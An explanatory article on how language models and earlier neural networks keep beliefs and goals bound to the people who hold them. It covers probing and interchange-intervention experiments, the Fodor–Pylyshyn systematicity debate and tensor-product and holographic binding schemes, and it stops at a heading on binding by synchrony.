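# How language models keep track of which entity holds which belief or goal

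## What does it mean to keep a belief or goal attached to its holder?

In the study of language models, binding means representing which items belong together, such as which person holds which belief. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. The texts people give it often include people who disagree, such as the two sides of a contract dispute, the characters in a novel, or a user and the colleague whose email the user has pasted in. To summarise such a text or act on it, the model has to keep each belief and goal attached to the person who has it, called the holder. Psychologists and neuroscientists have argued since around 1980 about how the brain matches colours to the right shapes, and since 2023 researchers have been tracing the equivalent process for words inside language models.

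Suppose a story says that Ann thinks the key is in the drawer and Bob thinks it is in the car. A list of the people and places would contain Ann, Bob, the drawer and the car. If Ann and Bob swapped beliefs, the list would stay the same, but Ann would look for the key in the car instead of the drawer. To predict where she will go, a model must therefore represent who holds which belief, as well as the items on the list.

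The same loss can occur in neural networks, which store information as vectors, or long rows of numbers. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with "cats chase dogs". If a network gave each word a vector and represented the sentence by adding them up, "dogs chase cats" would get the same vector, because addition ignores order. A separate vector for every combination ("Ann-thinks-drawer") would avoid the problem, but a thousand names and a thousand places would need a million vectors. Critics of neural networks made a related demand, called systematicity, that anyone who can think "Ann loves Bob" should also be able to think "Bob loves Ann".

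Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, turned the missing ingredient into a quantity. They worked with images, but the definition carries over. A feature code F marks which features occur anywhere in the scene, and an object code O marks which combinations occur. For the key story, F has a 1 for each of Ann, Bob, drawer and car. O has an entry for each possible pair (Ann–drawer, Ann–car, Bob–drawer, Bob–car) and reads 1, 0, 0, 1 before the swap and 0, 1, 1, 0 after it. Whoever knows O can work out F, but not the other way round. If Z is the model's internal representation, the binding information it holds beyond the list is

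I(O; Z | F) = H(O | F) − H(O | Z, F),

where H measures uncertainty in bits. When both arrangements of the key story are equally likely, H(O | F) is exactly one bit. A representation that keeps the beliefs with their holders removes that bit of uncertainty, and one that merely lists the items removes none of it.

The story's word order preserves the difference, but it is an open question whether the model turns that order into something it can use to answer a question about Ann. The model cannot have learned the answer in training. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) point out that a model can store in its trained weights that Paris is the capital of France, but a pairing that exists only in the present text has to be stored in the activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes that text.

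### Errors of binding, inference and use

Suppose a model wrongly answers that Ann thinks the key is in the car. If the story stated both Ann's and Bob's beliefs outright, the model has probably made a binding error, in which it has the right people and places but gives Ann Bob's belief. Answering "in the fridge", which neither of them believes, would be a different kind of mistake.

Huang and colleagues reproduce a clear example from images. Experimenters asked a vision-language model to describe one block in a grid of patterns, and it reported a triangle with an X inside, combining elements of that block and the one next to it. When the experimenters cut the grid into separate images, the model made significantly fewer such errors. This is good evidence that the model had trouble keeping the shapes apart, not recognising them. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025)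 traces binding errors of this kind to failures in the internal mechanism that ties features to locations.

An inference error occurs earlier, when the model works out what someone believes. If Ann instead leaves the key in the drawer and goes out, and Bob then moves it to the car, a model that overlooks her absence will again answer "car", but this time because it has inferred the wrong belief for Ann. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes a well-known example from 2023, in which Sam finds a transparent bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Sam can see the popcorn, yet GPT-3.5 assigned a 95% probability to Sam believing that the bag held chocolate. The story has no second person whose belief the model could have attributed to Sam by mistake. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), researchers have attributed many such errors to models' limited knowledge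 of the world, since a system that learns only from text has never seen a transparent bag.

In a use error, the model represents the correct attachment, but its answer or action does not follow it. It may report that Ann thinks the key is in the drawer and then predict that she will look in the car. The same survey of reasoning failures gives the example of Mary, who picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket without knowing that they are mouldy. Models correctly answer that she does not know, but then often predict that she will report the mould instead of paying. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) measured this gap on a large set of such stories. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, identified the character's mental state 99.4% of the time but predicted the resulting behaviour only 28.9% of the time. Adding a reminder about the mental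 state to the prompt raised accuracy on behaviour to 63.2%. Such a large gain would be unlikely if the model had been unable to work out what the characters knew.

Since one wrong answer can have any of these causes, experimenters need to vary the story. If the story states the beliefs outright, the model has nothing to infer, so a model that still answers "car" for Ann has some other problem. It may be biased towards "car", and will then repeat that answer after the experimenter swaps the two beliefs. Or it may be biased towards the last place mentioned, and will then change its answer when the order of the two sentences is reversed. A model that mixes up the holders will give Bob's belief as Ann's after either change. If the model answers the direct question correctly and fails only when it has to predict what Ann does, this suggests a use error.

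Questions and answers cannot always show whether a model has kept a belief or goal attached to its holder, though. The model might represent the attachment correctly inside and still answer a direct question wrongly, which would look the same from the outside as a binding error.

### How a belief differs from a colour

Much of the work on binding concerns plain attributes, such as the colour of a square or the country where someone lives. Beliefs and goals are more complicated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary philosophers characterise belief as a "propositional attitude", a stance that someone takes towards a claim. "Ann hopes the key is in the drawer" has the same holder and content as "Ann believes the key is in the drawer", but leads to different expectations about what she will do. So a model has to bind the holder, the attitude and the content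 together.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains that beliefs and desires also relate to the world in opposite ways. A belief is true if the world is as the believer takes it to be, while a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be as the person wants it. If a model records a red square as blue, the model is wrong. But if Ann believes the square is blue, the model can accurately record her belief even though the belief is false.

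Suppose the narrator now reveals that the key is hanging on a hook in the hall. Any question about the key now has three places as possible answers, and the model's own information supports the hook. The model should update its view of where the key is but continue to represent Ann as believing it is in the drawer. Psychologists designed false-belief tests around this gap between belief and reality. A goal, unlike a belief, is not mistaken when it differs from reality. If Ann wants the key in the drawer and it is on the hook, the sensible prediction is that she will move it.

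Attitudes can also nest. "Ann thinks Bob wants tea" describes Ann's belief about Bob's desire, and Bob may in fact want coffee. A model could ignore that this is only Ann's belief and conclude that Bob wants tea, or lose track of whose desire it is and conclude that Ann wants tea.

Keeping beliefs and goals attached to their holders matters most when a model has to predict what someone will do, because the prediction combines that person's beliefs with their desires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jay, who wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at a party. We predict that he will stay away. If a model attributed the news about the party to someone else, it would mispredict what Jay does even if it had recorded his wish correctly.

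Researchers in this area mostly use words like "belief" and "goal" functionally: a model represents Ann's belief if it contains information about what she takes to be true and that information shapes its answers about her. The words can still suggest to readers that a mind is present. Feng and Steinhardt write that a model "believes" a text when its answers agree with that text, and add in a footnote that the word is purely a notational choice. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) recommends reserving such terms for carefully specified functional roles.

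The functional reading has some support even when the holder is the model itself. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave a range of models 16 differently worded requests about the same uncertain fact, such as whether a patient has kidney disease. For the most capable models, a single number inferred from some of the answers predicted the others well. That makes "belief" a useful word for what the number measures. The result leaves open whether the model is conscious, but that doesn't matter for binding.

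### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a few facts about their construction are enough to follow the experiments on binding. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. The vector that a token carries from layer to layer is its residual stream. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out, each layer adds to this vector and does not replace it:

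new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output.

The MLP, a small network inside the layer, transforms each token's vector separately. Only attention moves information between tokens, so any link between "Ann" and "drawer" depends on attention.

Each layer has many attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes a query, a key and a value vector from every token's residual stream. The query works like a search term, the key like the label on a folder and the value like the folder's contents. For each token, the head takes the dot product q·k of that token's query q with the key k of every token it can attend to. The dot product is large when the two vectors point the same way. The head divides each dot product by the square root of the number of entries in the key vector, then converts the results into weights that add up to one. It uses these weights to average the values,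 applies one more transformation and adds the result to the residual stream of the token whose query it used.

When the model processes the question "Where does Ann think the key is?", an attention query at the last token might therefore match the attention key at "drawer" and retrieve the value stored there. This requires the vector at "drawer" to carry some mark that connects it with Ann. The model has to add that mark before it reaches the question. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, stress that a language model processes text in sequence, without access to what comes next. The vectors for the story are the same whether the question is about Ann, Bob or the weather.

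### Probes and interchange interventions

Researchers can look for such a mark with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a given piece of information from a model's activations. The simplest kind multiplies an activation vector by a matrix of learned weights and adds a constant to get a prediction. For the key story, a researcher would run the model on many variants, collect the vector at a chosen token and layer, and train the probe to predict whether Ann thinks the key is in the drawer or the car. The variants have to include swapped pairs, because otherwise the probe could succeed just by detecting that the story mentions a drawer.

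If the probe does well on new stories, the information is present at that spot, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes the problem to the disconnect between the probe and the model. The probe takes the model's activations as input but has no effect on the model, whose later layers may not use the information the probe found. Barez and colleagues add that a probe may pick up something that merely correlates with its target, or information left over from earlier processing. In experiments with artificial data, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that networks encoded properties they didn't need for their task.

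Binding makes the problem worse, because the complete text always contains the answer. A powerful probe with access to every token's vector could work out who thinks what from word order, as a human reader would, and its success would then reflect the probe's ability rather than what the model encodes. Researchers guard against this by keeping probes simple and checking how well the same probe learns random labels. Even so, a model can contain binding information and still perform poorly on tasks that need it. Huang and colleagues found that image models encode binding almost perfectly across all their tokens, but the single token meant to summarise the image holds less than half of the binding information. Systems built on models of this type still commonly assign features to the wrong objects.

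*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) firmly gives the usual advice to treat a probe's success as a hypothesis and test it by intervening. In an interchange intervention, researchers run the model on two stories and save the activations from each. They then replace a chosen part of the first story's activations with the matching part from the second, hold the rest fixed, and ask the question again.

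Suppose that in the second story Ann thinks of the cupboard and Bob of the garage. The researchers copy the activations at "cupboard" over those at "drawer" in the first story. If the model now answers "cupboard" for Ann and still answers "car" for Bob, those activations carry information it uses to answer about Ann. If its answers don't change, either it doesn't use those activations or it stores a second copy of the information elsewhere, so a null result is weaker evidence than a positive one.

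This swap shows where the model represents the place, but not where it represents the place's link to Ann. To test for that link, Prakash and colleagues used second stories with the same words in a different order. If a swap then makes the model give Bob's answer when asked about Ann, the copied part must carry information about who goes with what, because both stories contain the same places. They scored these tests by how often the model's answer matched the one their proposed mechanism predicts.

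Once a mechanism has been established in this way, a wrong answer about Ann is easier to diagnose. Suppose the story stated her belief outright and the model answered "car". The model has made a use error if the activations it normally relies on still link her to the drawer, and a binding error if they link her to the car. This diagnosis is uncertain because Prakash and colleagues ran their main experiments only on stories that the model had answered correctly, and a model that fails may be working in a completely different way.

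## Why did critics say neural networks could not bind reliably?

In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued against neural networks in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They reasoned from what human thought is like to what kind of machinery could produce it. Their target was connectionism, the view that the mind is a network of simple units that excite and inhibit one another through weighted connections. Today's language models descend from connectionist networks.

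### The 1988 argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn first argued that thought is productive. People understand sentences they have never met before, and although their brains are finite, there seems to be no longest sentence they could understand in principle. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, two leading connectionists, doubted this because people struggle with sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that such sentences overload memory, and that people easily follow the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built, which also puts one clause inside another. But they didn't want their case to depend on an idealised mind with unlimited memory, so they relied more on systematicity.

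Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Someone who learned English by memorizing a phrase book might be able to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, whereas a native speaker can say both. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thoughts are related in the same way, and were willing to bet that this is true of animals too, so that an animal that can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle can also learn to choose the reverse. Inference follows the same pattern. Anyone who can infer that John went to the store from a sentence that lists him among two or four shoppers can also infer it from one that lists him among three.

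Symbol systems, such as formal logic, explain all this easily. In a symbol system, a complex expression literally contains its parts, so the symbol for Mary is a piece of the symbol for "John loves Mary". Rules apply to expressions because of their form, so a rule that turns "P and Q" into "P" works whatever P and Q are. A system that builds "John loves the girl" from its parts therefore has everything it needs to build "the girl loves John".

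Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks do not build complex representations out of simpler ones. A researcher can label one unit "A and B" and another "A", and connect them so that the first excites the second. The network then in effect infers A, but it does not use the labels, and neither unit is part of the other. Similarly, a network with a unit for "John loves the girl" need not have one for "the girl loves John". Spreading each unit's role over many neurons would not help, they argued, because the pieces of such a pattern need not mean anything on their own. Connectionism therefore allows "punctate" minds, collections of unrelated abilities with arbitrary gaps between them, and Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the evidence showed that such minds "can't happen".

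The critics accepted that a network could be systematic. An engineer could build one to run a symbol system, but then the symbol system would explain the systematicity and the network would only be the hardware. Or a connectionist could stipulate that every network with a unit for one thought has a unit for its reverse, but would then have to explain why only networks of that kind occur in nature. This dilemma matters a great deal for a theory of the mind but less for anyone using a language model, because a model that ran a symbol system on its layers would still keep Ann's beliefs apart from Bob's.

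### The superposition catastrophe

Systematicity concerns which thoughts a system can have, while a binding error concerns which thought it has on a given occasion. Fodor and Pylyshyn encountered the binding problem when they examined a connectionist proposal to give the network units for words in particular roles. The belief that John loves Mary would switch on "John-agent", "loves" and "Mary-patient". Unlike a bare list of words, these units distinguish the belief from its reverse, which would switch on "Mary-agent" and "John-patient".

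Giving each person separate agent and patient units fails when a network must represent two beliefs at once. If someone believes that John loves Mary and that Bill hates Sally, the active units are John-agent, Bill-agent, loves, hates, Mary-patient and Sally-patient. The same six would be active if they believed that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. More specific units could be added, such as one for being the agent of a loving of Mary, but the number needed soon approaches the number of sentences in the language. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about as many well-formed twenty-word English sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

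The neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg, who described the same difficulty in the brain in the 1980s, called it the superposition catastrophe. If the brain represents an object by activating a group of neurons, then activating two groups together produces one larger group, with no record of which neuron belonged to which object. The philosopher David Chalmers calls such a blend an "unstructured sum". In *Connectionism and compositionality*, Chalmers (1993) agreed that a network has this problem if each concept has one fixed place in the network.

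The loss grows quickly with the number of characters. If a story has two characters with one belief each, two ways of matching characters to beliefs fit the same blend. With five characters and five different beliefs, 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways fit it. By the measure Huang and colleagues proposed, the blend leaves log₂ 120, or nearly seven, bits of uncertainty about who believes what.

### People make binding errors too

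Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt reported in 1982 that human vision sometimes has a similar problem. They flashed cards showing a row of coloured letters with a black digit at each end. Viewers had to report the digits first, which drew their attention away from the letters, and then say what letters and colours they had seen. A viewer shown a pink T and a green X would sometimes report a green T. Treisman and Schmidt called these errors illusory conjunctions. Viewers made them much more often than they reported a letter or colour that was not on the card, so they were wrongly combining features they had seen rather than just guessing at what they had missed.

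This mistake makes more sense if the brain registers colours and shapes separately and needs attention to join them, as Treisman proposed, than if the visual system has a separate detector for each combination of colour and letter. So brains also face the binding problem, and solve it imperfectly.

This weakens Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument less than it may seem to. A viewer who reports a green T on one card can see a pink T with a longer look, so the ability is there and haste interferes with it. Fodor and Pylyshyn drew the same distinction between ability and performance for hard sentences, which people often handle better with more time, more motivation or a pencil and paper. A critic could still deny that thought is as systematic as Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed. McLaughlin, a later co-author of Fodor's, defended the claim against such critics in *Systematicity redux* (2009).

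### Structured vectors

The connectionist Paul Smolensky accepted that systematicity needed explaining and tried to explain it with vectors. In his 1990 paper *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, he proposed giving each role its own vector, multiplying it with the vector for whatever fills that role, and adding up the results. Because each item is combined with its role before the addition, "Jack loves Jill" and "Jill loves Jack" have different vectors. A suitable network can also separate the combined vector into its parts. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, describes querying such a network with the vector for Jack and getting back Jack's role in the sentence.

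Guarini considers this a real alternative to a symbol system. The written sentence "Jack loves Jill" contains the word "Jack", but the row of numbers that represents the sentence need not contain the row of numbers that represents Jack.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected to this feature in their 1990 reply. In a symbol system, the parts of a representation are physically present, so they can cause what happens next. A rule can act on the word "Jack" because the word is there. They argued that the parts in Smolensky's vectors are only "imaginary" and so can't cause anything, and that a representation must contain explicit tokens of its parts to support structure-sensitive processing. They added that a sum of vectors can be split up in many different ways. Guarini replied that strings of letters can be too. A machine reading "Jack loves Jill" avoids dividing it into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill"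 because of how its designer built it, and a network can be built to split vectors correctly in the same way.

The same paper makes a further objection that is harder to dismiss. Fodor and McLaughlin accepted that Smolensky could wire a network to represent "a loves b" if and only if it represents "b loves a". But they argued that he could just as easily wire one to represent "a loves b" if and only if it represents the last of the Mohicans. Showing that a network can be systematic therefore doesn't explain why minds always are, which is what they wanted explained.

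Guarini replies that "connectionist architecture" is too loose a term for this objection to work. A network built to Smolensky's design can't represent Jack loving Jill without having what it needs to represent Jill loving Jack. That seems right, but the question is then why a brain or a trained model should have that design. Symbol systems face a similar question. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, admit that one could write a grammar in which only "a" may come first and only other names may follow it, so that most of the combinations are missing. They argue that this takes an extra rule, whereas systematicity doesn't. If so, the two sides disagree about what each kind of system does by default. A learning network's default depends on its training as well as its wiring, and this can be tested.

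### Chalmers's experiments

One of Chalmers's two objections to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was that it seemed to prove that no network could represent structure, even though everyone agreed that a network running a symbol system could. He compared them to a scientist who claims to prove that life cannot arise on any planet, then makes an exception for Earth when someone mentions it. If the proof fails for Earth, it may fail for other planets too. He thought the flaw was the assumption that a network always represents a concept in the same place. In many networks, the pattern for "John" changes with the word's position in the sentence.

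Chalmers supported his other complaint with an experiment, first published in 1990. He used five words for each of three slots (subject, verb and object) to make 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", and paired each with its passive, "Michael is loved by John". One network learned to compress every sentence into a pattern over 13 units and to recover the words from that pattern. A second network then learned to turn the pattern for an active sentence into the pattern for its passive without first recovering the words. Chalmers trained it on 75 pairs and tested it on the other 50. All 50 outputs decoded to the correct passive sentence, and the reverse transformation worked equally well.

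This is good evidence against the claim that structure must be explicit to have effects. The second network put John in the right place every time without ever having a separate token of "John". If it had only memorised its 75 pairs, it would have done no better than chance on the rest.

Chalmers's result is much weaker as evidence of human-like systematicity. The compressing network had already trained on all 250 sentences, so only the second network was tested on anything new. A follow-up, *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation*, reports that the compressing network generalised poorly when it trained on only a sample of the sentences. It attributes this to how Chalmers coded the words and reports that a better coding made generalisation perfect. Chalmers conceded that people do not need to hear more than half of all possible sentences to learn the passive.

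In 1994, Robert Hadley set a stricter standard called strong systematicity, which requires a network to handle a word in a grammatical position where it never appeared during training. He examined six connectionist models, including Chalmers's and Smolensky's, and found no clear demonstration of it in any. Phillips (2000), in *Constituent similarity and systematicity*, argues that standard networks of the period could not achieve it if each word had its own input and output units. If "Ann" as subject and "Ann" as object are separate units, and Ann is never an object in training, the network never learns what to do with the object unit, and nothing it has learned about the subject unit carries over.

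Chalmers also answered the demand that systematicity be a law. He said it does not matter that a network wired differently would fail to be systematic, since the same is true of the brain. Connectionists needed to identify a property that makes a network systematic and explain how normal development produces it. He thought they had identified the property but had not yet explained how it develops.

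### Lake and Baroni's tests

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested more modern networks in 2018. The networks had to translate simple commands into actions, for example "walk twice" into two walking steps. When the test commands were a random sample of the same kind as the training commands, the networks got more than 99% right. In another test, the training data included "jump" only on its own, alongside many combinations of other verbs. Anyone who knows "walk twice" and "jump" understands "jump twice", but the best network got only about 1% of the new "jump" commands right. When Lake and Baroni held out "turn left" instead, accuracy was around 90%, probably because left turns were part of many other commands in training. Fodor and Pylyshyn had predicted gaps like these, which depend on what happened to be in the training data.

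In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported in *Nature* that they had met the challenge by changing how a standard transformer was trained. Each training item was a small invented language, with a few examples and a question. "Fep" might mean a disc of a certain colour, and "blicket" might mean that the previous disc repeats three times. The meanings changed from one item to the next, so the network had to work them out from the examples instead of memorising them. In the test, one colour word appeared only by itself, and the network had to combine it correctly with the other words. Lake and Baroni reported that one version of the network was perfectly systematic. People given the same task matched the strict rules about 81% of the time. GPT-4, without any special training, reached 58%, though a score from 2023 is a poor guide to current models.

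Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version with the perfect score on 100 new queries in the same languages, trying each query with every assignment of words to colours. The network always answered correctly on 51 of them, sometimes on 24 and never on 25. One query that it often got wrong differed by a single colour word from one that it had passed in the original study. Its accuracy on that query was 62% when the held-out colour was green and 16% when it was yellow. Shuffling the examples, as Lake suggested, raised both figures but left a large gap between them.

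The network also did not generalize far beyond the rules in its training data. Those rules produced between two and eight discs, and the network could not learn to repeat something nine times, or even once. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained new networks without any rules of length four, those networks could not reliably handle rules of that length, even though their training included lengths three and five.

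The network's failures look more like missing abilities than slips. People scored 81% and made some similar errors, but limited memory or attention can't explain why yellow should be so much harder than green, or why repeating a disc once should be harder than repeating it three times. Goodale and Mascarenhas did not give their new questions to people, so their expectation that people would pass is very plausible but untested. They also studied a small network trained for a single task, so their results undermine Lake and Baroni's solution but are little evidence of what a model trained on most of the written record can do.

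### Do transformers meet the challenge?

Recent philosophical work disagrees about what would meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) points out that existing benchmarks mostly test systematic behaviour, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn argued about representations. Goodale and Mascarenhas agree, and illustrate the difference with a language of only four sentences: "a loves a", "a loves b", "b loves a" and "b loves b". A system that stored these as a list could answer perfectly and so behave systematically, but the list would not explain why all four sentences are on it. They conclude that networks without strong built-in constraints neither behave systematically nor explain why minds do.

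The philosopher Raphaël Millière takes the other side. In a talk at the Australian National University, he argued that evidence from deep learning shows the old dilemma to be false, because a network can have structure without copying a symbol system. Chalmers's small networks were already a modest example of this. In their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace disputes over what these models can do to deeper disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, which may be why better test scores have not ended this dispute.

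The transformer's design weakens part of the 1988 argument. Fodor and Pylyshyn's units for "John-agent" and "John-patient" had nothing in common, nor did the input units that Phillips criticised. A transformer starts with the same learned vector for "Ann" wherever the name occurs, and applies the same weights at every position. What it learns about Ann as a subject is therefore available, at least initially, when she appears as an object. This makes systematic behaviour easier to learn, but the results on the invented languages show that it doesn't guarantee it, because Lake and Baroni's network was also a transformer.

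Fodor and McLaughlin's demand that structure have causal effects was mostly a matter for argument in 1990, but researchers can now test it with an interchange intervention. If swapping the activations that seem to carry the structure changes the model's answer, the structure has causal effects, whether or not it counts as a symbol.

### What the argument predicts about Ann and Bob

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument implies that, unless a model has something that functions as a symbol system, success on "Ann distrusts Bob" does not guarantee success on "Bob distrusts Ann". Such a model's failures should depend on its training data. It might do well with common names and familiar plots, then get worse when the names are rare, when someone who is usually the victim becomes the suspect, or when the sentence is longer than usual.

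More specifically, the superposition catastrophe predicts that a model that only marked people as distrusting or distrusted could not track who distrusts whom in a text where both sentences are true. It would record Ann and Bob as both distrusting and distrusted, exactly as it would if each distrusted only themselves. If asked whom Ann distrusts, it could only guess or rely on the fact that people in stories distrust each other more often than themselves.

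An experimenter could check this by using invented names, reversing the sentences and adding a second pair of people. Even if the model's answers reversed with the sentences every time, Fodor and Pylyshyn could keep their position by arguing that training had produced a symbol system inside the network. Testing that claim would require examining how the model stores the link between Ann and the person she distrusts.

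## How could a network bind with tensor products or synchronised firing?

A network can avoid the superposition catastrophe if it combines each belief with its holder before adding the beliefs together. Smolensky proposed combining them by multiplication, while other researchers proposed having the units for a holder and a belief fire at the same moment. Both ideas are decades older than today's language models, but the arithmetic of the multiplication scheme also appears inside transformers.

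### Tensor products

In Smolensky's terms, a structure consists of roles and the fillers that occupy them. In the key story, the holders Ann and Bob can serve as roles, and the drawer and the car as fillers. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every number in the role's vector by every number in the filler's. The result is a grid of products called an outer product or tensor product, written ⊗.

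Let Ann be (1, 0) and Bob (0, 1), and let the drawer be (1, 0, 0) and the car (0, 1, 0). The third number leaves room for another place, such as a cupboard at (0, 0, 1). Each outer product then has two rows of three numbers, and the network adds the two grids together:

| | Ann ⊗ drawer | Bob ⊗ car | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Bottom row | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |

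To find out what Ann thinks, the network multiplies the grid by Ann's vector. This gives 1 times the top row plus 0 times the bottom row, or (1, 0, 0), which is the drawer. Bob's vector picks out the bottom row, (0, 1, 0), which is the car. If Ann and Bob swapped beliefs, the rows would swap too, so the two stories have different representations. The network can also find out who thinks the key is in the drawer by multiplying the grid by the drawer's vector. The result is Ann's vector, or the sum of Ann's and Bob's vectors if they both think so.

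A network can compute tensor products with units that multiply two incoming signals. It can also build the sum one belief at a time, so it can hold more beliefs than it can bind at once. Smolensky thought this suited human vision, which maintains a rich scene but seems to bind features in only a small region at any moment.

In this example each holder has its own row. Many networks of the 1980s similarly had a separate pool of units for each role. NETtalk, which learned to pronounce written English, had seven pools, one for each of seven letters of text. In *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, Smolensky objected that such pools keep items apart perfectly until they run out, and then there is nowhere to put another item. They also make it hard to treat similar roles in similar ways. Smolensky therefore wanted to spread the roles, as well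 as the fillers, over shared units.

### Cross-talk

If holders share units, their vectors may overlap. Suppose Bob's vector is (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). Bob ⊗ car then has the rows (0, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0), so the sum has the rows (1, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0). Looking up Ann returns the top row, which is the drawer plus 0.6 of the car. This leakage from one binding into another is called cross-talk. When both holders' vectors have length one, as they do here, its size is their dot product, 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6.

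The drawer is still the stronger answer, so a network that picked the best match would be right. But the leaks from people who share a belief add up. If a third person, Carol, has the vector (0.6, −0.8) and also thinks the key is in the car, asking about Ann returns the drawer plus 1.2 of the car. The best match is now the car, so the network makes a binding error even though it stored every belief correctly.

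With only Ann and Bob, the network can remove the cross-talk by using a different vector for the question. Multiplying the sum by (1, −0.75) subtracts three-quarters of the bottom row from the top row, which leaves (1, 0, 0). Smolensky proved that such a vector exists for every holder as long as the holders' vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Vectors of two numbers allow only two independent holders, so this method fails when Carol is added. The network must also work out the question vector for Ann from the vectors of everyone else in the story.

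Longer vectors help a great deal. Smolensky calculated that two holders with random vectors of length one and N numbers each overlap on average, ignoring the sign, by about

√(2 / (π(N − 1))).

With random vectors of 100 numbers, each additional binding adds cross-talk of about 0.08 times the strength of the right answer, so the total would match the right answer at around 13 bindings. Smolensky noted that this estimate is pessimistic because it adds up the leaks without letting them cancel. With the corrected question vectors, a network could keep up to 100 holders apart exactly. Random vectors are a generous assumption, though, because a network may give similar people similar vectors. That lets it apply what it has learned about one person to another, but it risks mixing up their beliefs.

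The scheme also depends on choosing suitable roles. If the network binds Ann and Bob to the role "believer", and the drawer and the car to the role "thing believed", it has the same problem as the agent and patient units that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised, because it doesn't bind the drawer to Ann.

### The cost of nesting

An outer product is much bigger than the vectors that go into it. If people and places each have vectors of 100 numbers, binding Ann to the drawer takes 100 × 100 = 10,000 numbers. Adding Bob's belief takes no extra numbers, because the network adds it to the same grid. But "Carol thinks that Ann thinks the key is in the drawer" requires Carol ⊗ Ann ⊗ drawer, which has 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 numbers, and one more person in the chain brings the total to 100 million.

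Recording whether Ann hopes or believes something also takes a third vector, which enlarges the grid as much as another level of nesting would. A grid of 10,000 numbers cannot be added to one of a million, so the network needs either separate storage for each depth or a way to pad the smaller grids.

Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, set out to bind vectors without making them grow. Plate had structures of this kind in mind, and named "cause", "think" and "believe" as words that call for them. His method replaces the outer product with circular convolution, which adds up the products in groups. For two vectors c and x with three numbers each, the outer product has nine entries, and circular convolution reduces them to three:

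t₀ = c₀x₀ + c₂x₁ + c₁x₂

t₁ = c₁x₀ + c₀x₁ + c₂x₂

t₂ = c₂x₀ + c₁x₁ + c₀x₂

The result is as long as the original vectors, so the network can add it to other bindings or bind it again.

To get x back, the network convolves t with a rearranged copy of c, in which c₀ stays in place and the other numbers run in reverse order. Each number in the result includes the corresponding number from x multiplied by c₀² + c₁² + c₂². For long vectors of suitable random numbers, the corresponding sum of squares is close to one. The result also includes many other products, which tend to cancel but leave some noise. The network therefore needs a second memory of all the items it might have stored, so that it can replace the noisy vector with the closest match, a step Plate calls cleaning up.

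This is an inefficient way of storing data. Plate estimated that a vector of 512 numbers could comfortably hold three pairs drawn from 1,024 possible items. Capacity grows almost in proportion to the length of the vector. Answers become less reliable as the number of similar candidates rises. For a vector encoding "Mark ate the fish", Plate calculated that a network would correctly identify Mark as the eater at least 99.6% of the time if its memory held three other people, and 98.4% if it held a hundred.

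Nesting makes the noise worse. Plate stored "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish" in another vector of the same size, with "Mark ate the fish" bound inside it. Extracting the eater directly from this vector gave Mark a score of 0.27, barely ahead of Paul at 0.23. When the system first recovered the inner sentence and cleaned it up before extracting the eater, Mark scored 0.62 and the nearest rival 0.47. The extra step works only if the inner sentence is already in the clean-up memory, so the network would first have to store any belief that hadn't been mentioned before.

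Circular convolution also gives the same result whichever vector comes first. If a network simply convolved the vectors for Ann, Bob and tea, it could not distinguish "Ann thinks Bob wants tea" from "Bob thinks Ann wants tea", even after adding vectors for "thinks" and "wants". Plate avoids this by binding each participant to a role, such as the eater or the thing eaten. "John saw the fish" and "the fish saw John" then have clearly different vectors.

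### Binding by synchrony

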